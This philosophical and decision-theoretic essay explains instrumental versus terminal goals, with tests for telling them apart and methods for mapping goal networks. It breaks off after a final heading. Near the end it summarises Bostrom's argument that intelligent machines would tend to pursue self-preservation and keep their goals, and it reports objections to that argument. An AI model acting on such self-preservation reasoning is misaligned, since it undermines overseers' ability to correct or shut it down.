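# Instrumental and terminal goals, and how to judge whether an instrumental goal serves its end

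## What instrumental and terminal goals are

A terminal goal is something that an agent (a person, a firm or anything else that acts on purpose) wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something that an agent wants because reaching it should help to bring about something else. Someone who saves for a holiday wants the money instrumentally, and may want the holiday for its own sake. Philosophers have made this distinction since antiquity under several names, including ends and means, final and instrumental goods, and intrinsic and extrinsic value. The distinction matters in practice because a person can fully achieve an instrumental goal and still get nothing she wanted for its own sake, which cannot happen with a terminal goal.

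Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile away sells it. She has to drive there, which means getting into her car, which means opening the car door, which requires her keys, so she puts them in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the supermarket, so she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

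The keys would still open the door, and the car would still reach the shop. But every step lost its point at the same moment, because each mattered only as a way to reach the next, and the last mattered only as a way to get chocolate. She still wanted chocolate after the news, and she found another way to get it.

An instrumental goal's *end* is the further goal that an agent hopes to serve by reaching it. An end may itself be instrumental. For example, driving is the end of opening the car door and also a means of reaching the shop. A *link* is the relation by which reaching one goal should help bring about the next, and a *chain* is a series of links from an action up to a terminal goal. Where the chocolate chain stops depends on the shopper. Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives the example of someone who simply enjoys eating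 chocolate. She doesn't want to eat it for the sake of anything it leads to, so eating it is a terminal goal for her. If she wanted the chocolate as a present for a friend, the chain would continue further.

### Why a chain of wanting has to stop

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from crafts that serve other crafts. Bridle-makers work for riders, and riders in an army work for the general, whose own end is victory. Aristotle argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". The bridle would matter only for the ride, the ride only for the battle and the battle only for something further, and nothing would be worth choosing for itself. The same problem arises when goals serve each other in a circle. A man who works only to pay for his car, and keeps the car only to get to work, has no reason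 to do both, even though each gives him a reason for the other.

This is a good argument for the modest conclusion that each chain needs something at the top that the agent wants for its own sake. It does not show that all chains have the same thing at the top, just as the fact that every river ends somewhere does not show that all rivers run into one sea. Aristotle himself introduces the single chief good with an "if", and a few pages later he allows for several final ends, in which case he is looking for the most final of them. He argues separately that happiness is that end. The argument also does not prove that nobody could live with empty desires. It explains what would be wrong with such a life, but a person might well pile up means for years without asking what they were for.

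Hume makes a similar point through a series of questions in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he does not hate it on account of anything else. He might also say that he needs health to do his work, that the work brings in money, and that money buys pleasure, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure.

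Hume thinks the chain of reasons stops at a feeling. Reasoning can tell the man that exercise keeps him healthy, but on Hume's account it could not give him his dislike of pain. Earlier in the appendix, Hume says that people who were wholly indifferent to an end would be just as indifferent to the means. Someone who didn't care about driving, for example, wouldn't care about finding the car keys.

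However, the conversation proves less than Hume wants. It shows that a person cannot justify a terminal goal by pointing to a further goal, since then it would not be terminal. Someone who thinks that reason can recognise certain things as good in themselves could accept the whole exchange and still reject Hume's claim about feeling. Nor does Hume treat pleasure and the avoidance of pain as the only terminal goals, since he goes on to call virtue desirable on its own account. And a man who runs out of answers may not have reached his terminal goal. He may just not know why he wants what he wants, so sorting people's actual goals into instrumental and terminal ones takes more than repeating "why?".

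Some philosophers doubt that chains of instrumental goals end in a terminal goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes an objection from the American pragmatist John Dewey. He held that the solution to one problem becomes the source of another and that an end in one context is a means in the next, so it is a mistake to seek a timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value derives from something else. He thought that even if a thing had value of its own, nobody could know it, so such value could play no part in reasoning. The encyclopedia's reply is that something may have such value even if we don't know whether it does.

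Neither objection does much to weaken the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals. Dewey's point requires us to concede only that a chain of goals can end in one place for one decision and in another place later. Beardsley's doubt is about what things are worth, but the definitions above require only that people want some things without wanting them for a further purpose.

### Utility, expected utility and beliefs

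Decision theory makes the distinction precise enough to calculate with. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or withhold it. He assigns each outcome a *utility*, which is a number for how good the outcome is by his terminal goals. Here the utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. He also believes that she has a 0.9 probability of living with penicillin and a 0.3 probability without it.

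The *expected utility* of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, all added up:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [utility of outcome × probability of outcome given the action]

EU(give penicillin) = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9

EU(withhold penicillin) = (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3

He should pick the action with the higher figure, so he gives the penicillin. The difference of 0.6 comes entirely from his sister's better chance of living. Penicillin has no utility of its own in the calculation and affects the result only by changing the probabilities.

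So outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities. Because both are numbers, they are easy to confuse, and Yudkowsky illustrates the confusion with an old argument for universal selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only her own happiness. A critic points out that she may die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others. The original claim was about utilities, meaning which outcomes the mother cares about, but this answer is about the expected utility of her action. In this model any agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, whatever outcomes it cares about, so we can't infer from her choice alone which outcomes she prefers.

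Penicillin affects the calculation only through the probabilities, so its instrumental value depends on what the brother believes about causes. Suppose he came to believe the probabilities were reversed, 0.3 with the drug and 0.9 without it. He would love his sister as much as before, and his utilities would still be 1 and 0, but he would now fight to keep the penicillin away from her. Many quarrels are likewise between people who share an end but disagree about what would achieve it. Two people who both want less crime can take opposite sides on banning guns because one expects a ban to lower crime and the other expects it to raise crime. Their shared end is probably itself instrumental to saving lives.

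A goal can be instrumental, with a clear end and a sincere belief that it serves that end, and still contribute nothing because the belief is wrong. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page, describes a man called John who wants to visit Mary so that he can borrow her car and play with her dog, whose company he enjoys for its own sake. He does not know that the car is in the garage for the weekend or that the dog died last week. His wish to visit makes sense given his beliefs, but the visit will get him neither thing.

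An agent can have a terminal goal without wanting it whatever its consequences. Yudkowsky asks what the brother should do if saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would withhold the penicillin, but it seems absurd to conclude that he had never wanted her to live for her own sake. The same arithmetic accounts for his choice. Suppose he assigns −1,000 to the loss of the Earth and still assigns +1 to her recovery, so that an outcome with both has a utility of −999. If her survival causes the disaster whether or not he treats her, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × −999, or about −899, and withholding it has one of about −300, so he withholds it. Her life still adds +1 to every outcome in which she lives, but the loss of the Earth outweighs it, and any terminal goal can be outweighed in this way.

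The bare formula has no room for instrumental goals, since it goes straight from actions to outcomes. They appear when the agent considers the events in between. If getting into the car leads to the shop almost regardless of how one gets in, then "get into the car" is a useful goal that saves the agent from working out every possible sequence of movements. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as this kind of shortcut, which the agent should drop wherever the usual link between event and outcome fails. For example, the shopper would not consider ripping off the car door with a steam shovel, even though it would get her into the car. She also doesn't need a separate terminal goal of opening doors, because her wish for chocolate and her belief that opening the door will help her get it are enough to make her open it.

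### Counting the same good twice

Adding steps to a plan doesn't make it more valuable if the result is the same. Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 to the shopper, and she is certain to get it whether she drives or orders a delivery. If she credits each step of the drive (keys, door, driving, arriving) with the value of what it leads to, the four steps add 40 to the chocolate's 10, for a total of 50. Ordering a delivery has one step, so its total is 20. Counting this way, she should always choose the plan with the most steps, even though either plan gives her only 10 of what she wants.

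Arbital warns that a sum of all the instrumental values in a web of causes is meaningless, because it may count the same value several times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a chain from A to Z in which only Z is good for its own sake. All the value comes from Z, so a shorter route that skipped several letters would lose no value. Double counting can also happen when the value of a whole is added to the value of its parts. Three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 total 60, but adding the three pairs they form, worth 30, 40 and 50, brings the sum to 180.

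The shopper may properly add the value of anything she wants for itself along the way. If she likes driving and values the drive itself at 2, the trip is worth 12 to her and the delivery 10, with each of the two goods counted only once.

### What "terminal" does not mean

A goal can be terminal without being important or coming last, although the word suggests both. The brother wants penicillin only as a means, yet he would give up a lifetime of chocolate for it, even though he may want chocolate for its own sake. Aristotle does hold that the end of a master craft is preferable to the ends of the crafts beneath it, but that ranking applies only within a single chain, where the lower goal gets its point from the higher one. A means to something great can easily matter more than a small pleasure in a different chain.

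A goal is terminal if it is pursued for its own sake, even if other goals come after it in time. Aristotle notes that some ends are activities, while others are products that activities leave behind. A woman who swims in a lake because she loves swimming reaches her terminal goal while she is still in the water. Her drive home comes later, but it is instrumental.

A goal can also be both instrumental and terminal. Aristotle sorts ends into three grades. People choose wealth and flutes for the sake of other things. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves, but also because they expect these to make them happy. Happiness, he thinks, is the only end they always choose for itself alone. The University of Hong Kong page gives freedom as an example of the middle grade: a person may want it because it promotes happiness and would still want it if it did not. If that person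 learns that freedom does little for happiness, they lose one reason for wanting it but still want it for itself.

The word "intrinsic", which many writers use where others say "terminal", causes a subtler confusion. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had long conflated two distinctions. One is between things that people value for their own sake and things that they value for the sake of something else. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. People can value something for its own sake even when its value comes from another source. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) uses the example of mementos, which connect their owner to someone she cares about, a connection she values in its own right. A woman may want to keep her dead mother's ring for its own sake, though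 it matters to her because it was her mother's and not because of the gold. She would not exchange it for an exact copy, even though the copy would remind her of her mother just as well.

Korsgaard thinks a gorgeously enamelled frying pan can be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. She also allows that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes only if they are useful. A cook might treasure such a pan for more than the meals it helps make, but stop treasuring it once it can no longer fry.

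Not everyone accepts these cases. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from W. D. Ross, the value lies in the fact that the pan plays this part in someone's life, and the pan itself has value only through its relation to that fact. This report need not settle whether the object or the fact has the value, because on either account the ring's owner has no further purpose in keeping it.

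The confusion does matter when it turns terminal goals into instrumental ones. Korsgaard rejects the inference that if a thing is good only because it is pleasant, it must be a mere means to pleasure. A pianist might give up playing if she stopped enjoying it. Her enjoyment is then a condition of her wanting to play, but it doesn't follow that she plays in order to get enjoyment. If she did, any equally pleasant pastime would suit her as well, and few pianists would accept such a substitute.

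## How to tell whether a goal is instrumental or terminal

Repeatedly asking "why?" can map a whole network of goals, but to tell whether a single goal is instrumental or terminal, it helps more to imagine a different situation and consider whether the person would still want it. Yudkowsky thinks questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" can often show people where their values came from, though he also warns in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that misleading dilemmas are common.

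Three such questions are useful, and it's best to ask them in the order below because the later ones are harder to imagine properly. Suppose a woman earns £40,000 a year and wants a promotion that would pay £50,000. When a friend asks why, she says it's for the money.

### The substitution test

*Suppose you could have the end without the goal. Would you still want the goal?*

Suppose the woman's employer will pay her £50,000 whether or not she takes the promotion. If she loses interest in the promotion, she wanted it for the money. If she still wants it, the money was not her whole reason.

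She has to imagine a substitute that leaves the promotion with nothing more to add to the end. If she instead pictures a £10,000 rise now and another £10,000 with the promotion, she will probably still want the promotion, even if money is all she cares about.

Still wanting the promotion doesn't make it a terminal goal, since it may serve an end she hasn't mentioned. Similarly, someone may oppose a ban on guns because he expects it to raise crime, but still oppose it even if crime would fall to nothing with or without the ban. Yudkowsky suggests that such a person may also value freedom, which may itself be a terminal or instrumental goal.

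The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces William Frankena's list of things that might be good in themselves, which includes security, power, experiences of achievement, and reputation and esteem. A promotion might lead to any of these, so the woman can repeat the test for each, for example by supposing that her colleagues would respect her just as much in her current job.

### The broken-link test

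*Suppose the goal would not lead to the end. Would you still want the goal?*

In this test, the end is still out of reach. The woman imagines that the firm has frozen salaries, so the new post comes with its title and duties but pays £40,000. The shopper in Yudkowsky's chocolate example faced this test for real when she heard about the earthquake, and she took the car keys out of her pocket.

If the woman would accept the post without the rise, something other than this year's salary attracts her. It could still be money, because a more senior title might get her a better-paid job elsewhere in two years. To rule that out, she has to suppose that the promotion would never bring her extra money, even indirectly.

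A refusal can mislead too. She might turn down the unpaid promotion even though she would love the work, because she needs another £10,000 for rent and the new post would leave her no time to earn it from an evening job. The substitution test avoids this problem because her money is safe in that scenario, so it's worth using both tests.

### The isolation test

*Suppose the goal existed alone, with no effects. Would it be worth anything?*

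This question comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who proposed in *Principia Ethica* (1903) asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". He later argued against the view that only pleasure is good in itself by comparing two worlds. One contains nothing but pleasure, and the other has slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore found it absurd to call the first world better.

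If the woman imagines the promotion without the pay, the respect, the more interesting work and even her pleasure at the news, all that remains is a new job title that nobody sees. Few people would want that. The isolation test removes all the promotion's effects at once, so she doesn't have to list every end it might serve.

Someone who tests a goal by imagining it without what it leads to can remove too much. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake, but in a universe without Lincoln or the proclamation, it would be just a pen. Similarly, a woman who wants recognition from colleagues whose judgement she trusts can't imagine having it in a universe without colleagues. She should take away what the recognition leads to and keep the history and relationships that make it the thing she wants.

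Moore's question is also about what is good, which can differ from what somebody wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain's health, which is good for the villain, although one might well think it bad that he is healthy. He may still want his health for its own sake. To sort his goals, we need to ask what he would want in isolation, leaving aside whether he ought to have it.

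### What choices and refusals show

Watching what people choose, instead of relying on what they imagine, may not show whether a goal is instrumental or terminal, because the same choice can come from quite different goals. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant tries to learn her preferences from her choices. She may like vegetables more, in which case eating them is an end in itself, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

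Watching Alice make the same choice many times may not show why she makes it. She might care only about taste and score vegetables at 5 and ice cream at 2. Or she might score the taste of vegetables at 1 and of ice cream at 4, but expect a health benefit worth 6 from the vegetables, which makes the totals 7 and 4. Vegetables lead by 3 points in both cases. In the model of choice that Marklund and colleagues use, how often she picks an option depends only on the difference between the totals, so she would pick vegetables about 95% of the time either way.

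To help tell the two Alices apart, we can apply the substitution test by offering her ice cream that is just as healthy as the vegetables and observing her choice. The Alice who cares only about taste still prefers the vegetables by 5 to 2, while the Alice who cares about health now prefers the ice cream by 10 to 7.

A refusal can be as ambiguous as a choice, because a bad enough side effect can make people give up something they want for its own sake. The brother who would let his sister die rather than have a black hole swallow the Earth still wants her to live for her own sake. If the woman would turn down a promotion that meant moving away from her children, that shows she cares more about being near them, but not whether she wants the promotion as a means. A good test question therefore changes only the link between the goal and its end, without adding a new harm.

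When the harm can't be excluded, regret can be a clue that a goal is terminal. Yudkowsky says that he would cry over his sister even though he would withhold the penicillin, but nobody cries over the penicillin. If the woman has all the money she wanted and still regrets missing the promotion, she probably wanted it for something besides money. Regret is only a clue, since people can also regret giving up a habit.

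### Goals that are part of their ends

Philosophers call something that serves an end by being part of it a *constitutive means*. For example, someone on holiday might play a good round of golf for the sake of having a good holiday. The golf is part of the good holiday, whereas booking the flight helps cause it.

Constitutive means, which are parts of the end they serve, don't fit a simple split between instrumental and terminal goals, because a person can want the part both for itself and for the sake of the whole. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, argues that Aristotle thought of *eudaimonia* this way. People usually translate the word as "happiness", but Ackrill thinks it is closer to "the best possible life". On his reading, the activities that make up such a life are for its sake and are also ends in themselves.

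The broken-link test gives a strange result for the golf. We can easily imagine a flight that doesn't lead to a good holiday, for example because it lands in the wrong city. It is much harder to imagine that the golf is just as good as before but adds nothing to the holiday, because enjoying the golf is part of having a good holiday. We would have to change either the golf or her idea of a good holiday. When we can't imagine a goal failing to serve its end without changing one or the other, the goal is probably part of that end.

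The difference affects what she should cut. She would lose nothing by skipping the flight if she could reach the hotel without it, but if she skipped the golf to get to the good holiday sooner, she would lose part of the holiday. Not every part of a good whole is worth wanting alone, though. Hardly anyone would want to hear a single note of a melody without the rest. So a goal that is part of its end may or may not also be terminal.

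### Does everyone want only their own satisfaction?

A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck looks like a clear counterexample to the view that all people ultimately want only their own satisfaction. If that view is right, every other goal is instrumental and these tests are unnecessary.

Someone who believes people are always selfish can reply that perhaps the mother knew she would live the rest of her life in grief and guilt if her son died, and preferred death to that. This is a claim about which outcomes she cares about, unlike the reply that she valued her choice above the others, and the truck example alone doesn't refute this claim.

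The substitution test works better. As Yudkowsky points out, a person who cared only about her own states of mind would not care which of two futures she got if those states were the same in both. Suppose the mother has a drug that would remove all her grief and guilt and leave her convinced for the rest of a long life that her son was alive and well. If she wanted only her own satisfaction, she should let the truck hit him and take the drug. It seems very likely that many mothers would still push him out of the way. This is a guess rather than an experimental result, but anyone who defends universal selfishness has to say that no mother would push him.

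They could answer that the thought of taking the drug would disgust her, and that she saves her son to escape the disgust. But decades of contentment would far outweigh a moment's disgust. And it's hard to see why the drug would disgust her if she didn't care whether her son was really alive.

The argument for universal selfishness contains two mistakes. The first is treating a result of an action as its purpose. The mother would be glad if she and her son both survived, but it doesn't follow that she acts in order to be glad, just as runners wear out their shoes without running for that purpose. The second is confusing a thought with what the thought is about. To save her son, the mother has to imagine him alive, and her imagining is a state of her own mind, but it is about her son. Yudkowsky argues that someone who acts on the thought "my son is alive" is trying to bring about a future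 in which he is alive, rather than one in which she has that thought.

People can still be selfish. Someone who gives to charity for the warm feeling, and would be just as happy to get it from a pill, gives as a means to his own satisfaction. The tests can identify him because other people would answer differently.

### Dewey's objection that no end is fixed

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey objected to the idea that people settle their ends first and then look for means. He argued that people revise their ends when they learn what the means require, so no end is fixed. The woman may learn that the new post takes sixty hours a week and would keep her from seeing her daughter in the evenings. If she no longer wants the promotion a month later, it seems odd to say that it was ever her terminal goal, even if she had passed all three tests.

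But learning what the promotion involves could change her mind in several ways. She may want it as much as before but want her evenings with her daughter more, in which case her terminal goals haven't changed and one has outweighed the other. Or she may discover that the job is mostly budget meetings, which she had never pictured, and so isn't what she wanted. She has revised a terminal goal only if she understands the job and stops wanting it for itself.

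This last kind of change does happen, and the best reply to Dewey is to accept it. A goal is terminal if a person wants it for itself now, whether or not she always will. She can therefore have a terminal goal and still be open to revising it.

Theories of practical rationality also allow for giving up ends. Suppose the woman intends to get the promotion and believes that she must work longer hours to get it, but does not intend to work them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways she could become coherent. She can decide to work the hours, give up the promotion, or stop believing that the hours are necessary. The supplement describes the change of belief as less rational than the other two, which makes sense if her only reason for it is that she dislikes long hours.

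Dewey makes a different argument in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). He describes a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating, reading and earning money. While the man is simply enjoying them, each has an intrinsic value that no substitute could supply. But Dewey thinks that when the man has to give up one to have another, he must judge them by some further end, and they are then means to that end.

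A terminal goal can compete with another without becoming instrumental, contrary to what Dewey's view implies, because comparing two things doesn't require a further end that both of them serve. The brother who gives up his sister to save the Earth cares about both but cares about the Earth more. We can represent how much he cares with utilities, but the utilities are not a third thing he is trying to get.

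Dewey is right that answers to the tests can go out of date. Someone who has just learned what a goal will require should repeat the tests.

### When the tests disagree, or the answer is "partly both"

The tests can give different results for the same goal, usually because the imagined situation changed more than it should have. Suppose the woman would still want the promotion if her pay rose anyway, but would refuse it without a rise. She may have imagined a rise that still left her wanting more money, or she may be unable to afford to take the promotion without one. She should correct for both and ask herself again.

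She might instead accept the promotion at her present salary but not want it if she could have £50,000 in her present post, which looks more puzzling. One explanation is that on £50,000 she could afford to cut her hours and paint, which the new post would rule out. She may still want the promotion for itself to some degree, but painting matters more to her. If the isolation test gives the odd answer, she can put back the relationships she removed, such as her colleagues' good opinion of her work, and see which one makes her want the promotion again.

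Yudkowsky doubts that people store the full history of how they came to value things, so their answers to hypothetical questions are partly guesswork. If the woman remembers receiving a large bonus and still applying for senior posts just as eagerly, that may be better evidence about her than what she thinks she would do.

The answer is often that she wants the promotion both for itself and for what it brings. There is nothing wrong with that. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates counts things that people welcome for both reasons as the best goods. But "partly both" is vague, and it may be possible to split the goal into parts that are more clearly instrumental or terminal.

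Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, separates a virtuous action from *acting virtuously*, which means doing that action as an exercise of one's good character. The distinction helps explain why Aristotle seems to treat brave and generous actions as ends in themselves, but also as done for the sake of something further, since nobody would go into battle unless some good came of it. A soldier's brave action is for the sake of the city's safety, while acting virtuously is an end in itself, even though he can't act virtuously without doing the brave action.

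The woman might likewise find that she wants the promotion for the salary and wants to do difficult work well for its own sake. If so, the promotion may not be a terminal goal, because she could do difficult work somewhere else.

If she can't split the goal, she can at least estimate how much of her wish for it depends on the end. Suppose she would work up to ten extra hours a week for the promotion with a pay rise, but only up to four if it could never bring her any money. Then very roughly 40% of her wish for the promotion does not depend on money. The figure is rough because the tenth extra hour is probably harder for her than the first. Some of the four hours may also be for other ends, such as respect, and she can remove those ends the same way to see how many hours are left.

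## Laying out the chain from actions to terminal goals

Ben wants to be close to his partner Ana's family. Her parents and grandmother live an hour away and speak Spanish but very little English, and Ben knows perhaps fifty words of Spanish. It is January, and the whole family will spend two weeks together in the summer, so he wants to be able to hold a conversation in Spanish by then. He is considering keeping up a daily streak on a language app, seeing a tutor once a week, or spending a year in Spain on his own.

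Ben can sort these goals with the tests above. If Ana's family became fluent in English overnight, he would lose most of his interest in Spanish, so that goal is mainly instrumental. He would want to be close to them even if nothing else came of it, so closeness is a terminal goal for him. But to see how a streak on an app should lead to closeness, and what else each idea would do to his life, he has to lay out the whole network.

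### Asking "why?" and "how?"

Most people start a decision by collecting options, and only then ask what is good or bad about each. The American decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, calls this backward and recommends starting with what one cares about. Put in order, his advice comes to this:

1. Write down everything you hope to achieve, each item as a verb and an object, such as "avoid pollution of the aquifer".
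2. Ask of each item, "Why does that matter?" If the answer is another goal, write it above the item and draw an arrow up to it. If you have no further answer, the item may be a terminal goal.
3. Ask of each item, "What could bring that about?" Write the answers below it, with arrows running up.

Keeney applies this to an oil pipeline. Following the authorised safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which makes accidents less likely. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less damage to the environment. They also keep the pipeline running, which cuts repair costs and raises revenue. Following the procedures therefore leads to four separate goals. When the company compares designs, it should count only those four, because giving extra credit for construction quality would count the same benefits twice, as in the chocolate example.

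When Ben asks why the streak matters, he answers that it makes him practise every day. Daily practice matters because he will remember more words, and he can't talk without words. The tutor and the year in Spain matter because they would make him speak. His first network looks like this:

- App streak → daily practice → more words → conversation by summer
- Weekly tutor → practice in speaking → conversation by summer
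- Year in Spain alone → a great deal of practice in speaking → conversation by summer
- Conversation by summer → closeness to Ana's family

So far the year in Spain looks best, since even the first six months would give Ben more practice than the tutor could. He then asks the downward question. When he asks what could bring about a conversation, he thinks of speaking Spanish with Ana at dinner. When he asks what could bring about closeness, he realises that some of the answers need hardly any Spanish. He could cook with Ana's grandmother, help her father in the garden and go to the family's Sunday lunch every week. A year in Spain would rule out nearly all of this, so he adds an arrow from the year in Spain to closeness, marked with a minus sign.

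Each arrow means only that Ben expects one thing to help or hurt another, and he would need probabilities to say by how much. He should also leave out causes he can't influence. Ana's parents might take up English, which would help a lot, but he can't plan on it.

How far up the network should go depends on the decision. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, describes his example of an environmental agency dealing with carbon monoxide. The agency could aim to reduce emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm it does to their health. Each aim serves the next, and each later aim gives the agency more options. For example, the agency has a reason to hand out carbon monoxide alarms if it aims to protect health, but not if it aims only to reduce emissions.

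However, an aim can also be too broad to help. Someone planning dinner wants a good life, but most of what makes a life good has nothing to do with dinner. Keeney therefore lets the network for a decision stop at goals that are ends for that decision, even if they serve something further. For Ben, stopping at "hold a conversation" is too early, because it leaves out the Sunday lunches and makes the year in Spain look good. "Have a happy life" is too broad. Closeness to the family seems about right, and would be even if it weren't terminal.

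*Value-Focused Thinking* uses a separate diagram for goals that are part of their ends, as the golf was part of the holiday. This diagram is a hierarchy that shows what each broad goal consists of. Preventing children's deaths in car accidents belongs under preventing anyone's death, and Ben's closeness to Ana's grandmother belongs under his closeness to the family.

### The goals people leave out

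A network can only contain goals that somebody has thought of. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how many of their own goals people can list. Participants wrote down every goal that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then saw a master list of about thirty goals, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and noted which of those they had already written down.

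In one study, 62 business students considered how they would choose a school. On average, they ticked 13.6 goals on a list but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. Among 70 students on a weekend executive course, the figures were 14.3 and 6.6. Even the 28 students who were choosing a summer internship at the time, and who had a week to think about their goals with a reminder partway through, ticked 14.8 and had thought of only 6.8. All three groups missed slightly more than half of the goals they later accepted.

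The internship students rated the goals they had missed nearly as important as the ones they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 out of 9. In the executive group, 35% had not thought of the goal they later ranked first.

People given a long list of sensible goals might tick some that they don't really care about. To check for this, Bond and colleagues added a goal that none of the students had mentioned, being able to mentor other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't simply rating everything highly. But a goal can start to seem important once somebody suggests it, and the ratings can't rule that out. The studies also didn't test whether people with fuller lists make better decisions.

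Keeney saw the same pattern when he interviewed 12 executives in the mid-1990s about the aims of Seagate Software, a new firm that the disc-drive maker Seagate had assembled from about a dozen others. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and as a group they agreed that the combined list was what the firm wanted to achieve. On average, though, each had named only about 14, or 36%.

People often seem to miss goals because they consider only part of a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students why they had overlooked some of their goals in choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

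The same paper compared several ways to help people list more of their goals. In its largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 goals for an internship and then got a second chance. Those who only reviewed their lists added about half a goal. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half of their important goals added 2.8, and those who were also asked for at least nine more added 4.9. The added goals were about as important to the students as their original ones. In another experiment, giving people four sample goals at the start didn't help, perhaps because the samples fixed their attention on similar goals.

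So Ben should assume that his list is about half finished and try to double it. His first list was all about Spanish. On a second attempt he might add spending his evenings with Ana, keeping his job and holding on to his savings. The year in Spain threatens all three, but Ben couldn't weigh them against it while they were missing from the network.

### Several means, several ends

Psychologists have studied networks like Ben's as mental structures. Kruglanski and colleagues (2002), in *A Theory of Goal Systems*, treat goals and means as linked ideas, so thinking of one tends to bring the others to mind. In this line of work, people's choices depend on the shape of the network as well as on how much they want each end.

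When several means serve one end, Kruglanski calls the pattern *equifinality*. The app, the tutor and Spanish at dinner all lead to the conversation, so if the tutor moves away, Ben can try something else. But means that share an end aren't always interchangeable. The app teaches words and the tutor gives practice in speaking, and Ben needs both. Including these intermediate goals in the chain shows him what he would lose without the tutor. If he had drawn the arrows straight from each means to the conversation, he might have thought that a longer streak on the app could replace the tutor.

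In *multifinality*, one means serves several ends. At Sunday lunch Ben practises his Spanish, gets to know the family and spends time with Ana. Because his free time is limited, the lunch can be worth more to him than an activity that is slightly better for his Spanish but serves no other end.

However, people may underrate a means that serves several ends. In *The Dilution Model*, Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski (2007) found that people judged a means less effective for an end when they learned that it also served another. In one experiment, people tried a pen with a built-in laser pointer. Those who had used both functions were less likely to choose it later, when they only needed to write. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that each additional end weakens the mental link between the means and its existing ends, and that people take a weak link as a sign that the means doesn't work very well.

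This way of judging is sometimes reasonable, because things that do two jobs often do each of them worse. A sofa bed, for example, is usually less comfortable than a bed. But a pen doesn't write badly because it has a laser pointer built in. Ben could make the same mistake by feeling that Sunday lunch isn't proper study because it is also a pleasant meal. To check, he can cover up the other arrows and ask how much Spanish he would speak in three hours at that table, compared with an hour with the tutor. Once he has judged each arrow separately, he can consider what the lunch does for him overall.

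The year in Spain is an example of *counterfinality*, in which a means serves one end and hurts another. The harmed goal may be unrelated, such as Ben's savings, or it may be further up the same chain, where the harm is easier to miss. The year would probably improve Ben's Spanish more than anything else on the list, but it would keep him away from the people he wants to talk to. If he checked only whether each goal served the next one up, he would approve of the year in Spain, so he has to follow every arrow to the top.

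### Goals that are useful for almost anything

Arrows lead from money, health and general skills to nearly every other goal. Ben's savings could pay for the tutor, presents for Ana's family or a deposit on a house, and he will enjoy the summer more if he is well. These goals are especially useful to people who don't yet know what they will want. If Ben and Ana separated, he would have little reason to pay for the tutor, but he could still use his savings for other things.

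In *The Superintelligent Will*, which considers what highly intelligent machines would do, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence and keeping one's present final goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. When Gallow modelled an agent with randomly chosen desires, he found that it would lean towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but he found no such general bias towards survival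 or acquiring resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. These objections leave largely intact Bostrom's claim that such goals are useful, but they weaken his inference that agents are likely to pursue them. Similarly, the many uses of money give Ben a reason to accept more of it if he gives up nothing for it, but they don't show that he should take a second job and miss the Sunday lunches.

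### Why intermediate goals help

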